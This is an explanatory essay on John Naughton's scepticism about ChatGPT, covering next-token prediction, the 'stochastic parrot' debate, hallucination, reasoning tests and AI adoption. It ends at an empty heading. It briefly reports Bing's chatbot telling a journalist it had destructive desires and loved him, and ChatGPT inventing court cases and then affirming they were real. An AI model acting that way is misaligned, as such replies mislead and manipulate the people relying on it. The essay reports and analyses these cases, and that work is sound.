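# John Naughton's scepticism about ChatGPT and large language models

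## Who is John Naughton, and what did he first say about ChatGPT?

John Naughton (born 1946) is an Irish academic and journalist who writes the technology column of The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, and a blog called Memex 1.1. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. From December, Naughton wrote sceptically about it and about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind such chatbots, which can write and converse because they have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Naughton thought ChatGPT was a useful but overhyped tool. He also thought people were wrong to see a mind in it, though he revised part of that view later in 2023.

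John Naughton is a systems engineer who became a historian of the internet, according to the profile by CSAP, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He joined the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, in 1972 and retired in 2011 as professor of the public understanding of technology. At Cambridge he has held a research fellowship and run a programme for visiting journalists. His books include *A Brief History of the Future*, about the internet's origins. In July 2026 he wrote on Memex that he had produced 50 newspaper columns a year since the mid-1980s, which comes to about 2,000. He told the University of Cambridge that this double career was "a foot in both graves", a phrase he took from the Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien. He kept his Observer column when the paper passed to Tortoise Media, a news company, in 2025 under a deal signed the previous December (Tobitt,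 2024).

### What a language model does

Naughton based his case on how these programs work, and for that he relied on Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London. He borrowed an example from Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A language model prompted with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan's point was that the user is really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed across the huge public stock of English text, even though the exchange looks like a history question and its answer.

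The model itself is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as punctuation marks. Its output is a list giving each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the Moon sentence, most of the probability should fall on "Neil". Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this process, called next-token prediction, until the reply is complete. Because the software doesn't always draw the most probable token, the same question can get different answers on different days.

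Shanahan set two other prompts beside the Moon sentence. "Twinkle twinkle" leads to "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed leads to "the Shire". A reader knows that Armstrong really walked on the Moon, that Frodo went home only in a novel, and that "little star" is just how the rhyme goes. The model performs the same operation in all three cases, and people judge whether a continuation is true of the world.

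A chatbot needs more than this core. Developers have to write software that alternates between the user's turns and the model's, and they have to get the model to answer questions at all, because in ordinary text a question often isn't directly followed by an answer. Shanahan described one way to do this, which is to put a hidden passage before the user's words that presents what follows as a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable AI agent, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Developers also train the model further on people's ratings of its replies, but in Shanahan's view this does not change the basic point.

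Naughton concluded from all this that chatbots involve no "black magic", only a well-understood computational process. He was right about the procedure, but less so about what happens inside the network as it turns a text into probabilities. Shanahan left that open, writing of the model's internal mechanisms "whatever they are". Shanahan later thought that readers had taken him for more of a debunker than he was. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) said he wished he had worded some sentences more carefully, and that he had never meant such systems were "just" next-token predictors. His subject was when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it fits a bare model badly and a simple chatbot only loosely, but fits better as developers add sight, web access, the ability to run code, and finally a body. Shanahan therefore gave Naughton a sound description of how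 the models work, but less support than Naughton may have supposed for conclusions about what they could never do.

### A bland column and a spreadsheet

In December 2022 Naughton asked ChatGPT to write a column in his style and found the result bland. One request to the first public version is a weak test of style, but he also warned readers about its authoritative tone, which was the more important observation. A model that has learned from encyclopaedias and newspapers will write in their register, whether a statement is true or a hallucination (a plausible statement that is false or invented). People are used to taking fluency as a rough sign that a writer knows the subject. Fluency is a much weaker sign of this in a language model, and a reader who doesn't already know the answer has little else to go on.

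Naughton's posts on his blog, Memex, in December 2022 were more interested than dismissive. He recommended an essay on whether ChatGPT would kill the student essay, and agreed with Carl Hendrick, who had taught English for 15 years, that people needed to pay attention to what the program could do. On 19 December he linked to a piece by the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought ChatGPT excelled at ordinary bureaucratic prose and that the rewards for producing it would fall. Naughton added that the piece was especially worth reading for people in fields where such apps would become commonplace tools ("think spreadsheets or Google Search").

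Naughton's January 2023 column built on that aside, comparing ChatGPT to the spreadsheet and predicting that it would become as mundane as Excel. The broadcaster John Humphrys, discussing the column for YouGov, called him "pretty relaxed" compared with academics who feared for the jobs of professors, programmers and journalists. But Naughton also argued that people generally overestimate the short-term impact of new communication technologies and grossly underestimate their long-term implications, a maxim usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara. He wrote that ChatGPT was at best an assistant that augments what people can do, and that it was here to stay. Someone with these views will sound sceptical when a technology is new but may sound quite different a decade later.

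In an earlier column, *The dream of augmentation*, Naughton had traced the word "augment" to the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who thought of computers as "power steering for the mind". Augmentation in this sense means using technology to extend what people can do rather than replace them. Naughton wrote that the dream had become a bit tarnished, because the companies that hand out free tools also exploit the people who use them. So when he called ChatGPT an augmentation, he was praising it with some reservation.

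The comparison with the spreadsheet is encouraging for anyone worried about jobs. Dan Bricklin invented the computer spreadsheet in 1979, and by his account some early users finished a day's work in an hour and took the rest of the day off. That did not last, but according to *AI and the automation of work*, employment in accounting rose after Excel and the PC arrived. This is only one occupation and one tool, though, and a chatbot's answers are harder to check, which bears on Naughton's own warning about tone. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic its user specifies, and anyone who doubts a total can click on the cell and read the formula, whereas a chatbot's answer has no formula that a user can read. A spreadsheet also does one kind of work, while in 2022 Shanahan was already listing summaries, screenplays, logic puzzles and translation among the uses of a single language model.

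Naughton predicted that ChatGPT would become an ordinary tool. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million, or roughly one in ten people on Earth, by October 2025, according to "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman" (Tech.eu, October 2025). Offices have been slower to adopt such tools, which are much less established there than Excel is in accounts departments. In July 2026 Memex quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought that most companies' first step, giving every employee the Copilot assistant, had mostly failed.

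Naughton was proved right about reach fairly quickly, but "mundane" is harder to defend. In July 2026 he recommended a commentary by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama on Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The company had announced that only a handful of organisations would get the model, because it could break into computer systems. The same month Naughton published *The six principles of AI – a king's speech for Andy Burnham*, in which he imagined a British law against releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". His imagined speech still had the government using AI mainly to assist human decisions, so he had kept the idea of augmentation, but he was clearly no longer thinking of office software.

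### Eliza, and who gains

By early 2023, curiosity had turned to alarm. On 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Its replies included statements that it would like to be human, had destructive desires and was in love with him. Naughton responded on 5 March with *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done*. He thought the panic and the rush of investors' money were both out of proportion to a machine that predicts words. He called such machines "stochastic parrots", a term he borrowed from researchers who had criticised them. He also wrote that chatbots had replaced crypto as the next big thing, which confirmed that the tech industry "has the attention span of a newt".

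Naughton attributed the panic to an old habit of humanising machines. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published Eliza, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched what the user typed for a keyword and applied a fixed rule to turn the sentence into a reply, or fell back on a stock phrase. In an exchange that Smithsonian magazine reprints, the remark that men are all alike drew the response "In what way?", and the conversation continued much as one between friends might. People still attributed understanding to the program, and Weizenbaum later devoted much of his life to warning about AI. Naughton thought humanising Eliza had been absurd. He found it more forgivable with ChatGPT, because the program could apparently respond intelligently, "but it's still daft".

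The parallel with Eliza is good evidence about how people react to chatbots, but much weaker evidence about the chatbots themselves. If users saw a mind in a few hundred lines of keyword rules, then the feeling Roose reported of talking to someone is weak evidence that anyone is there. But Weizenbaum could have pointed to the rule behind any reply Eliza gave, whereas no one wrote ChatGPT's replies or the rules that produce them. Knowing that Eliza understood nothing therefore doesn't tell us how much, if anything, ChatGPT understands.

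Naughton also objected to calling language models "AI". Regarding them as "intelligent", he wrote, required "a pretty impoverished conception of intelligence". He didn't say what a richer conception would include, so the claim is difficult to test. He did quote two people who disagreed with him, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They thought such systems might count as intelligent, or even in some way conscious, depending on the definitions. They also thought that definitions built around human beings were of little use and that a more precise vocabulary was needed. Naughton agreed about the vocabulary. His own usage later loosened. In an early 2025 column, *AI as the Moneypenny of the 21st century*, he described AI agents (programs that take a goal and work out the steps towards it) as "quasi-intelligent systems".

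The "real harm" of the March headline was material. If chatbots turned out to be "spreadsheets on steroids", as a colleague of his put it, Naughton thought the main winners would be the huge corporations that own the cloud-computing centres where language models run. He compared them to the sellers of picks and shovels in earlier gold rushes. He also complained that nobody was talking about the environmental impact of this computing. He gave no figures and spent only two or three sentences on the subject, after many more on the hysteria, so he was calling for attention more than making an argument. He returned to the subject in February 2026, when he lectured to the Royal Geographical Society on "The Materiality of AI", and again that July, when he wrote on his blog that the cloud was a brilliant metaphor for hiding cables and data centres.

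Later in March 2023, Naughton asked why so many chatbots had appeared at once. He used the economist W. Brian Arthur's idea of combinatorial innovation, which is that new technologies are mostly new combinations of existing ones. Once the components are available, several people will tend to combine them at about the same time. In this case, Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind these models, in 2017. The web supplied the text, and cloud companies rented out the computing power. OpenAI showed that the public wanted the result, and within four months Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Baidu had all released chatbots.

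Naughton predicted from this that chatbots would become commoditised, meaning interchangeable. The inference is reasonable if the components stay available to everyone, and they have stayed available to the largest firms. Google's Gemini app had hundreds of millions of monthly users by late 2025, so OpenAI's head start did not keep the public to one supplier. However, counting users monthly gives a higher figure than counting them weekly, as OpenAI does, and large audiences for both products don't prove that people see no difference between them.

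Commoditisation also fits the picks-and-shovels comparison. When many firms can assemble the same product, the profit tends to go to whoever sells the scarce component. In March Naughton expected this to be the cloud companies. By September 2023, in *How savvy trillion-dollar chipmaker Nvidia is powering the AI goldrush*, he had moved one step down the supply chain, and the picks and shovels were now Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The company had just taken in $13.5 billion in a quarter, at least $2 billion more than Wall Street analysts had predicted.

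## Are language models only parrots?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random. Most of the paper is about the problems with ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the biases in training text that nobody has documented. Bender and colleagues introduce the phrase late in the paper, where they discuss why people take a model's output for meaningful writing.

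Their explanation starts from a distinction between form and meaning. Bender (2024) counts marks on a page, bytes and the movements of speech as form, and defines meaning as the relationship between form and something outside language. The kind of language model the 2021 paper discussed trains only on form, so it can learn which words go together but has nothing outside language to connect them to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990, with a comparison that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese.

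Bender and colleagues also argued that people in conversation keep track of what the other person knows and wants, and bring the same habit to anything they read. Readers therefore find a purpose behind a model's words even though nobody put one there. In their view, a language model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". This view had some experimental support. Researchers had removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that the models of the time had been relying on them. That evidence covers only models from before 2021, but the argument about form, if sound, applies to text-trained models of any size.

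### Mata v. Avianca

Naughton used the phrase on 4 June 2023, in *A lawyer may have got ChatGPT to do his research*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a food trolley injured his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because the time limit had passed. In reply, Mata's lawyers cited more than half a dozen earlier cases that seemed to support them. Avianca's lawyers and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, looked for these cases and found that none existed.

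ChatGPT had made up the cases in the brief. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had practised law in New York for three decades, but he had never used ChatGPT before and said he was unaware that its content could be false. He had asked it whether the cases were real, and the reply was yes.

Naughton saw this as another sign of a general madness about AI. He wrote that chatbots "do nothing else except make statistical predictions" of the next word, and that intelligent people kept falling for them. The 2021 paper had warned of this sort of harm, citing a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew.

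According to Naughton's headline, the lawyer was not the biggest fool in AI. He thought the bigger ones were people in the industry itself. That week many of them, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Naughton asked why, if they believed this, they didn't stop. He thought they couldn't, because they served corporations, which he called the "genuinely superintelligent machines" and which exist to maximise shareholder value. His question is a good one whether or not the danger is real, since it is about whether people act on what they profess. But if chatbots were only the parrots he described, extinction would be a strange thing to fear from their successors, and Naughton doesn't consider in the column whether chatbots might do more.

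### Why likely words can be false

Court citations show how prediction goes wrong. They follow a strict pattern of names, volume, court and year, which a model can learn from many examples. An invented citation fits this pattern as well as a real one. Unless the model has also learned the particular case, it has little basis for producing the real citation instead of an invented one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made this idea precise. They imagined a pile of plausible statements, half of them true statements from the training text and half of them random falsehoods. The model sorts the pile. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it more probability than an even spread over all the falsehoods would. They proved that

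error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true share of the training text. Both subtracted terms are usually small. For example, each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that sorts right birthdays from wrong ones no better than a coin toss has a sorting error of one half, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

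A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Much the same is probably true of obscure court decisions.

The proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction, which Naughton blamed for the errors. As Kalai and colleagues point out, human speakers also produce one word at a time. In their account, the errors come from fitting a model to the patterns of text, and a system that produced whole documents at once would make them too. A model can avoid such errors by admitting that it doesn't know. Most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. *On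 the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate replies during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which also discourages models from admitting ignorance.

Errors of this kind were still easy to produce in May 2025. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each made up a title for his doctoral dissertation. None of the models was searching the web.

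OpenAI, which employed three of the paper's four authors, published the clearest comparison of error rates alongside the paper in September 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, with slightly fewer correct answers. Everyday questions are easier than these, and many chatbots now search the web, so neither 75% nor 26% is the error rate an ordinary user would see.

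Nobody should expect the rate to reach zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. It also cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably good at judging whether their own answers are correct. So Schwartz's follow-up question was more reasonable than it sounds, but he was wrong to treat the reply as independent confirmation, since it came from the same source as the cases.

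### Bob, Alice and the caged parrot

In the summer of 2023 Naughton gave up part of the parrot view. A friend had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, with a puzzle about Bob, Alice and a parrot in a cage, asking where each of the three would believe the parrot to be. Naughton wrote that GPT-4's answer undermined an assumption "many of us made", that such models could not reason.

Psychologists call puzzles of this kind false-belief tests, and use them to find out when children grasp that other people can be mistaken. In the usual version, one person leaves an object somewhere and goes out, a second person moves it, and the first comes back. The solver has to track where the object really is and, separately, what each character has seen, since that determines what the character believes. A solver who just names the object's latest position will be wrong about the person who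 was out of the room. This puzzle is unusual because the parrot is both the object and one of the believers.

A single correct answer would refute the claim that a model can never reason, but only if the model worked the answer out, which is hard to know from one puzzle. False-belief tests have been published since the 1980s, often with their solutions, and Alice and Bob are stock names in puzzles. GPT-4 may therefore have been completing a familiar story, though textbooks seldom ask what the object itself believes. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so one correct answer doesn't show how often the model would get the puzzle right.

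Altered versions are a better test. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman used a story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still answered chocolate. Its answer seems to have followed the standard story rather than what Sam could see.

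Michal Kosinski of Stanford included such alterations in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). He used 40 newly written tasks, each in eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions right. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of a six-year-old child. The friend's result was therefore probably not a fluke, but GPT-4 still failed at least one version of a quarter of the tasks. Naughton was right to drop the flat denial, though the results did not justify confidence that GPT-4 reasoned reliably.

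The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted conversions like this in *On overexcitable children* in the spring of 2023. He expected people to change their minds one at a time, each after seeing an AI succeed at a task they had designed themselves and cared about, until only a few ideologues were left to explain that it was all "just a parrot trick". Naughton fits the pattern fairly well, except that the task was his friend's. But he conceded less than Aaronson might have liked, since a model could reason about Bob and Alice and still lack understanding in Bender's sense.

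### Two hundred product ideas

Later in 2023 Naughton wrote about creativity, another ability that people had thought safe from machines. He quoted Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, that GPT-4 had generated "more, cheaper and better ideas" than students. The study behind this claim, *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (2023), by Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, compared GPT-4's ideas with 200 drawn at random from those of 50 students on a course in 2021. Naughton's column wrongly said that GPT-4 had competed against 200 students.

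The task was to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. GPT-4 produced 100 ideas from the students' own instructions and another 100 after seeing six ideas that had scored well in earlier years. The researchers then recruited Americans of college age online to rate how likely they would be to buy each product, with about 20 people judging each idea. A further panel rated novelty. These are the results in the final version, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), by Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues:

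| Source of ideas | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4, six examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% |

The version available to Naughton, *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, gave nearly the same purchase figures. In the fairest comparison, between the students and GPT-4 without examples, 15% of the model's ideas made the top 40, against 2.5% of the students'. More persuasive wording doesn't explain the gap, because the ratings hardly changed when the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. The model had an even larger advantage in speed. It produced its 200 ideas in 15 minutes, and a person typically produces five in that time, according to a summary by Nielsen (2023), *AI Is More Creative Than 99% of Humans*.

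Purchase intent is only a stated preference, since nobody bought anything, but it is a reasonable measure of a rough idea. Naughton reported the result on that measure correctly. Later work showed a weakness in GPT-4's ideas, which resembled one another more than the students' did. Terwiesch and colleagues also found lower diversity in all the earlier studies they re-examined. Newer models did better but still fell short of people. The lack of diversity gives the parrot view some support, because a system that learns to favour probable continuations might well behave this way. The view is harder to reconcile with the top 40 ideas, since haphazard stitching shouldn't beat business students at finding things people want.

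### The dispute over understanding

Bender has not changed her position. In 2025 she and Alex Hanna wrote that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent" (quoted in Lupyan, 2025, *Large language models have learned to use language*). In May 2026 she explained in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* that the phrase was one of several attempts, including "synthetic text extruding machine", to make vivid what models do when people use them to produce text. Lupyan, who studies language and thought, considers the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the field "deeply divided".

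The disagreement is partly about the word "meaning". If meaning is a link between words and the world, then training on text alone leaves it out by definition. In an older theory, distributional semantics, a word's meaning consists of its relationships to other words, and language models learn those relationships. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the parrot argument works only on the first conception. No experiment can settle which conception is right. Many models now also train on images, so the premise that they learn from text alone no longer holds for them.

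Experiments can test the narrower claim that models only reuse surface patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues gave several models the rules of invented languages without any examples. They chose rules that conflicted with ordinary usage, so that a model following familiar word patterns would tend to make mistakes. They tested each rule 50 times on each model. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

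This is good evidence against what Zimmerman and colleagues call the strong parrot hypothesis, and against Naughton's "nothing else" if he meant that the predictions rest on surface patterns. They don't claim that the models understand as people do, and they found that familiar phrasing repeatedly made the output more ordinary. They also accept that one could describe everything the models did as pattern matching. That concession matters less than it may seem, because Shanahan's account of prediction doesn't specify what goes on inside the network.

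Some researchers have therefore examined the models' internal states. Gurnee and Tegmark found that those of Llama-2, a model from Meta, encode places and times in an orderly way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cautions that a researcher may be able to extract information that the network itself never uses. To rule this out, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

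Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model's internal activity in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had evidently used an intermediate step that appeared nowhere in the text. They also found a partial explanation for hallucination. By default the model tended to decline questions about people, but recognising a name switched this tendency off. If the model recognised a name but lacked the facts, it could invent them. The researchers' methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

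The best remaining case for the parrot view is about truth and responsibility. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that models which write out their reasoning are no longer mere parrots, since they gain information from their own words, but that they still lack a firm tie to the truth. And nobody takes responsibility for a chatbot's statements the way a lawyer does for a brief, which is why Schwartz had to answer for the cases ChatGPT invented. The paper also objects to the label on practical grounds, because people who think of these systems as parrots may underestimate them, take fewer precautions and see less need for regulation. This objection is awkward for Naughton, who used the label to deflate the industry and has also argued for laws to restrain it.

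## Is the AI boom hype that will pass?

Naughton has claimed that AI will spread more slowly than its promoters expect and that investment in it is a bubble, meaning a rise in spending and share prices that later profits can't justify. Either claim could be true without the other. Railways powered a century of industrial growth, but the railway mania of the 1800s bankrupted thousands of investors, according to Morningstar's *Have AI's four horsemen arrived*. A technology can also spread slowly and still repay its investors.

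### Gartner's curve and the tractor

In *The hard truth about AI? It might produce some better software* (13 January 2024), Naughton argued that AI would spread slowly. He thought "legions of hitherto normal people", including economists, had become overexcited about generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or code resembling its training data), and he recommended two antidotes.

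The first was the hype cycle, a chart from the consultancy Gartner that plots people's expectations of a technology as it matures. Gartner (2025) divides the curve into five phases:

- **Innovation trigger:** a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
- **Peak of inflated expectations:** use grows, but there is still more hype than proof.
- **Trough of disillusionment:** the excitement fades, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
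- **Slope of enlightenment:** early adopters start to benefit, and others work out how to fit the technology to their organisations.
- **Plateau of productivity:** the benefits reach more users and the technology becomes mainstream.

Gartner thinks technologies often take three to five years to move through the hype cycle, and that some drop out along the way. Naughton noted that Gartner had placed generative AI at the peak, with the steep decline still to come.

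His second antidote was Hofstadter's law, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's half-joking rule that a difficult task always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Naughton illustrated it with an article on tractors from The Economist's Christmas issue. American farmers could buy tractors from early in the twentieth century, but fewer than a quarter of farms had one in 1940. According to the article, adoption was slow partly because early tractors were less useful than their backers believed. The labour market also had to change, since farmers with cheap farmhands had little reason to replace them, and farmers had to reorganise their farms around the machine. Naughton expected the changes that AI's promoters predicted to come late as well.

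The tractor is the better of these arguments, because it's doubtful that most technologies follow Gartner's curve. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which did go through the five phases. Generative AI was not among them. The Economist reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024, extending an earlier analysis by the investor Michael Mullany. It traced breakthrough technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement to despondency and then to widespread use. Many others became common without the slump. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) also looked for the cycle in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies. Any test of this kind is further limited because Gartner's analysts decide when a technology enters the trough.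 Ethan Mollick, whom Naughton had quoted on GPT-4's product ideas, told The Economist that this was "vibe-based data".

Generative AI has moved along Gartner's chart as Naughton expected. It was in the trough by August 2025, when BigDATAwire (2025) reported that many company projects were stalling and that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for AI. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, wrote that Gartner assessed 30 generative AI technologies in May 2026 and put none of them on the plateau.

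But people kept using the technology while it was in the trough. Gartner (2025) described generative AI features as "ubiquitous" in the software that businesses already owned. In January Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on AI would rise 44% that year to $2.52 trillion, even though it expected AI to stay in the trough all year. By July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) showed language models as the most mature technology on the chart, with assistants such as ChatGPT due to reach the plateau soon. The trough is a fall in expectations, so we need figures on use to tell whether a technology is spreading slowly.

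### A quarter of American businesses

The main American figures on firms' use of AI come from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Until late 2025 the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. In November 2025 it changed the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the rise to the new wording, because many firms use AI for marketing or administration. The earlier figures were therefore low mostly because the question was narrow, though some researchers had taken them as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, which would have seemed to support Naughton.

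On the new question, AI use reached 25.0% of US establishments by December 2026, up by almost half in about a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Use varies widely by firm size and industry. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

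The consultancy McKinsey reports a much higher figure. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and 89% said their organisations regularly used AI. The two surveys are compatible because the Census Bureau counts each business once, and most American businesses are small. In McKinsey's survey, more than a third of respondents at AI-using organisations worked for ones with revenues of at least $1 billion, and such an organisation counts as a user if a single department uses AI.

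The Census survey also allows a rough test of Hofstadter's law, because it asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In the third quarter of 2023, shortly before Naughton's column, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but TechInformed reported that it grew by 14%. Later it grew faster than firms expected, and by late 2025 expectations and use roughly matched. In December 2026 use was 2.3 percentage points ahead of the forecast from six months earlier. So the law held at about the time Naughton cited it, but not afterwards. However, these are firms' short-term forecasts about themselves, whereas Naughton mainly doubted promoters who predicted a transformation of society.

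AI agents may be another example of Hofstadter's law. In October Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed them and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. But Gartner also expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

AI has spread faster than the tractor did, as an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser while a farmer had to buy a tractor. But The Economist's third reason, the need to reorganise, has held up well. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The roughly 6% of organisations that gained most had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. Naughton made a related point on Memex in June 2026, when he quoted the basketball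 coach John Wooden's advice never to mistake activity for achievement and wrote that it applied to much of the "AI-slop" then appearing.

The labour-market reason has some support too. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected the job market to stay quiet for another year, with little hiring and little firing. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes a few AI-heavy industries in which output per worker is climbing while payrolls shrink. Goldman's research suggests that wider upheavals of this kind tend not to happen until a recession. Naughton was therefore too cautious about how quickly businesses would start using AI, but he has so far been mostly right about how quickly it would change them.

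### The exception for programmers

In the January 2024 column, Naughton allowed writing software as one possible exception. The obstacles that tractors faced are lower there. Programmers already work at computers, and one programmer can start using a language model without reorganising the firm. Programmers can also find many errors immediately by running the program, which lawyers can't do with a brief.

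He returned to the subject in March 2025, in *Now you don't even need code to be a programmer*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program in plain English and accepting whatever code the model writes. Naughton thought this would change programmers' jobs without abolishing them, because somebody still had to know what to ask for and whether the result was any good. He spoke well of Simon Willison's account of coding with language models, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Willison was a good example of Naughton's point because he is an experienced programmer.

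Making an exception for programming has turned out to be right. By May 2026, Gartner had placed coding assistants on the "slope of enlightenment" in its hype cycle, ahead of most generative AI. In the McKinsey survey, about two in ten organisations were using coding agents at scale, and 32% had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

Early evidence on productivity was less encouraging. In early 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and its tools are now old, but it is a good reason to be wary of the 80% in McKinsey's survey, who were also judging their own productivity. In February 2026 METR reported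 that newer tools probably did save developers time. It could not reliably measure how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI, which is itself a sign of how much the work had changed in a year.

Naughton's prediction about jobs looks right for programmers as a group but doubtful for beginners. Lichtenberg reported in December 2026 that unemployment among young tech workers had risen above the rate for tech workers overall. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August that covers more than programmers. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

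Layoffs show less of an effect. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but only about 1,200 in the last month. This count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised, where beginners would suffer most, and may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes Goldman's view in August that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

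Experienced programmers have done better than new ones, as we would expect if expertise still counts. This supports Naughton for now, but people usually acquire that expertise in junior jobs, so the same pattern could lead to a shortage of experts.

Programming also shows why his two claims need separate answers. Willison (2026) quotes Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and thought it would not matter in the long run if AI companies never got their money back and the stock market crashed, because programming had "changed forever, anyway".

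### The bubble in five stages

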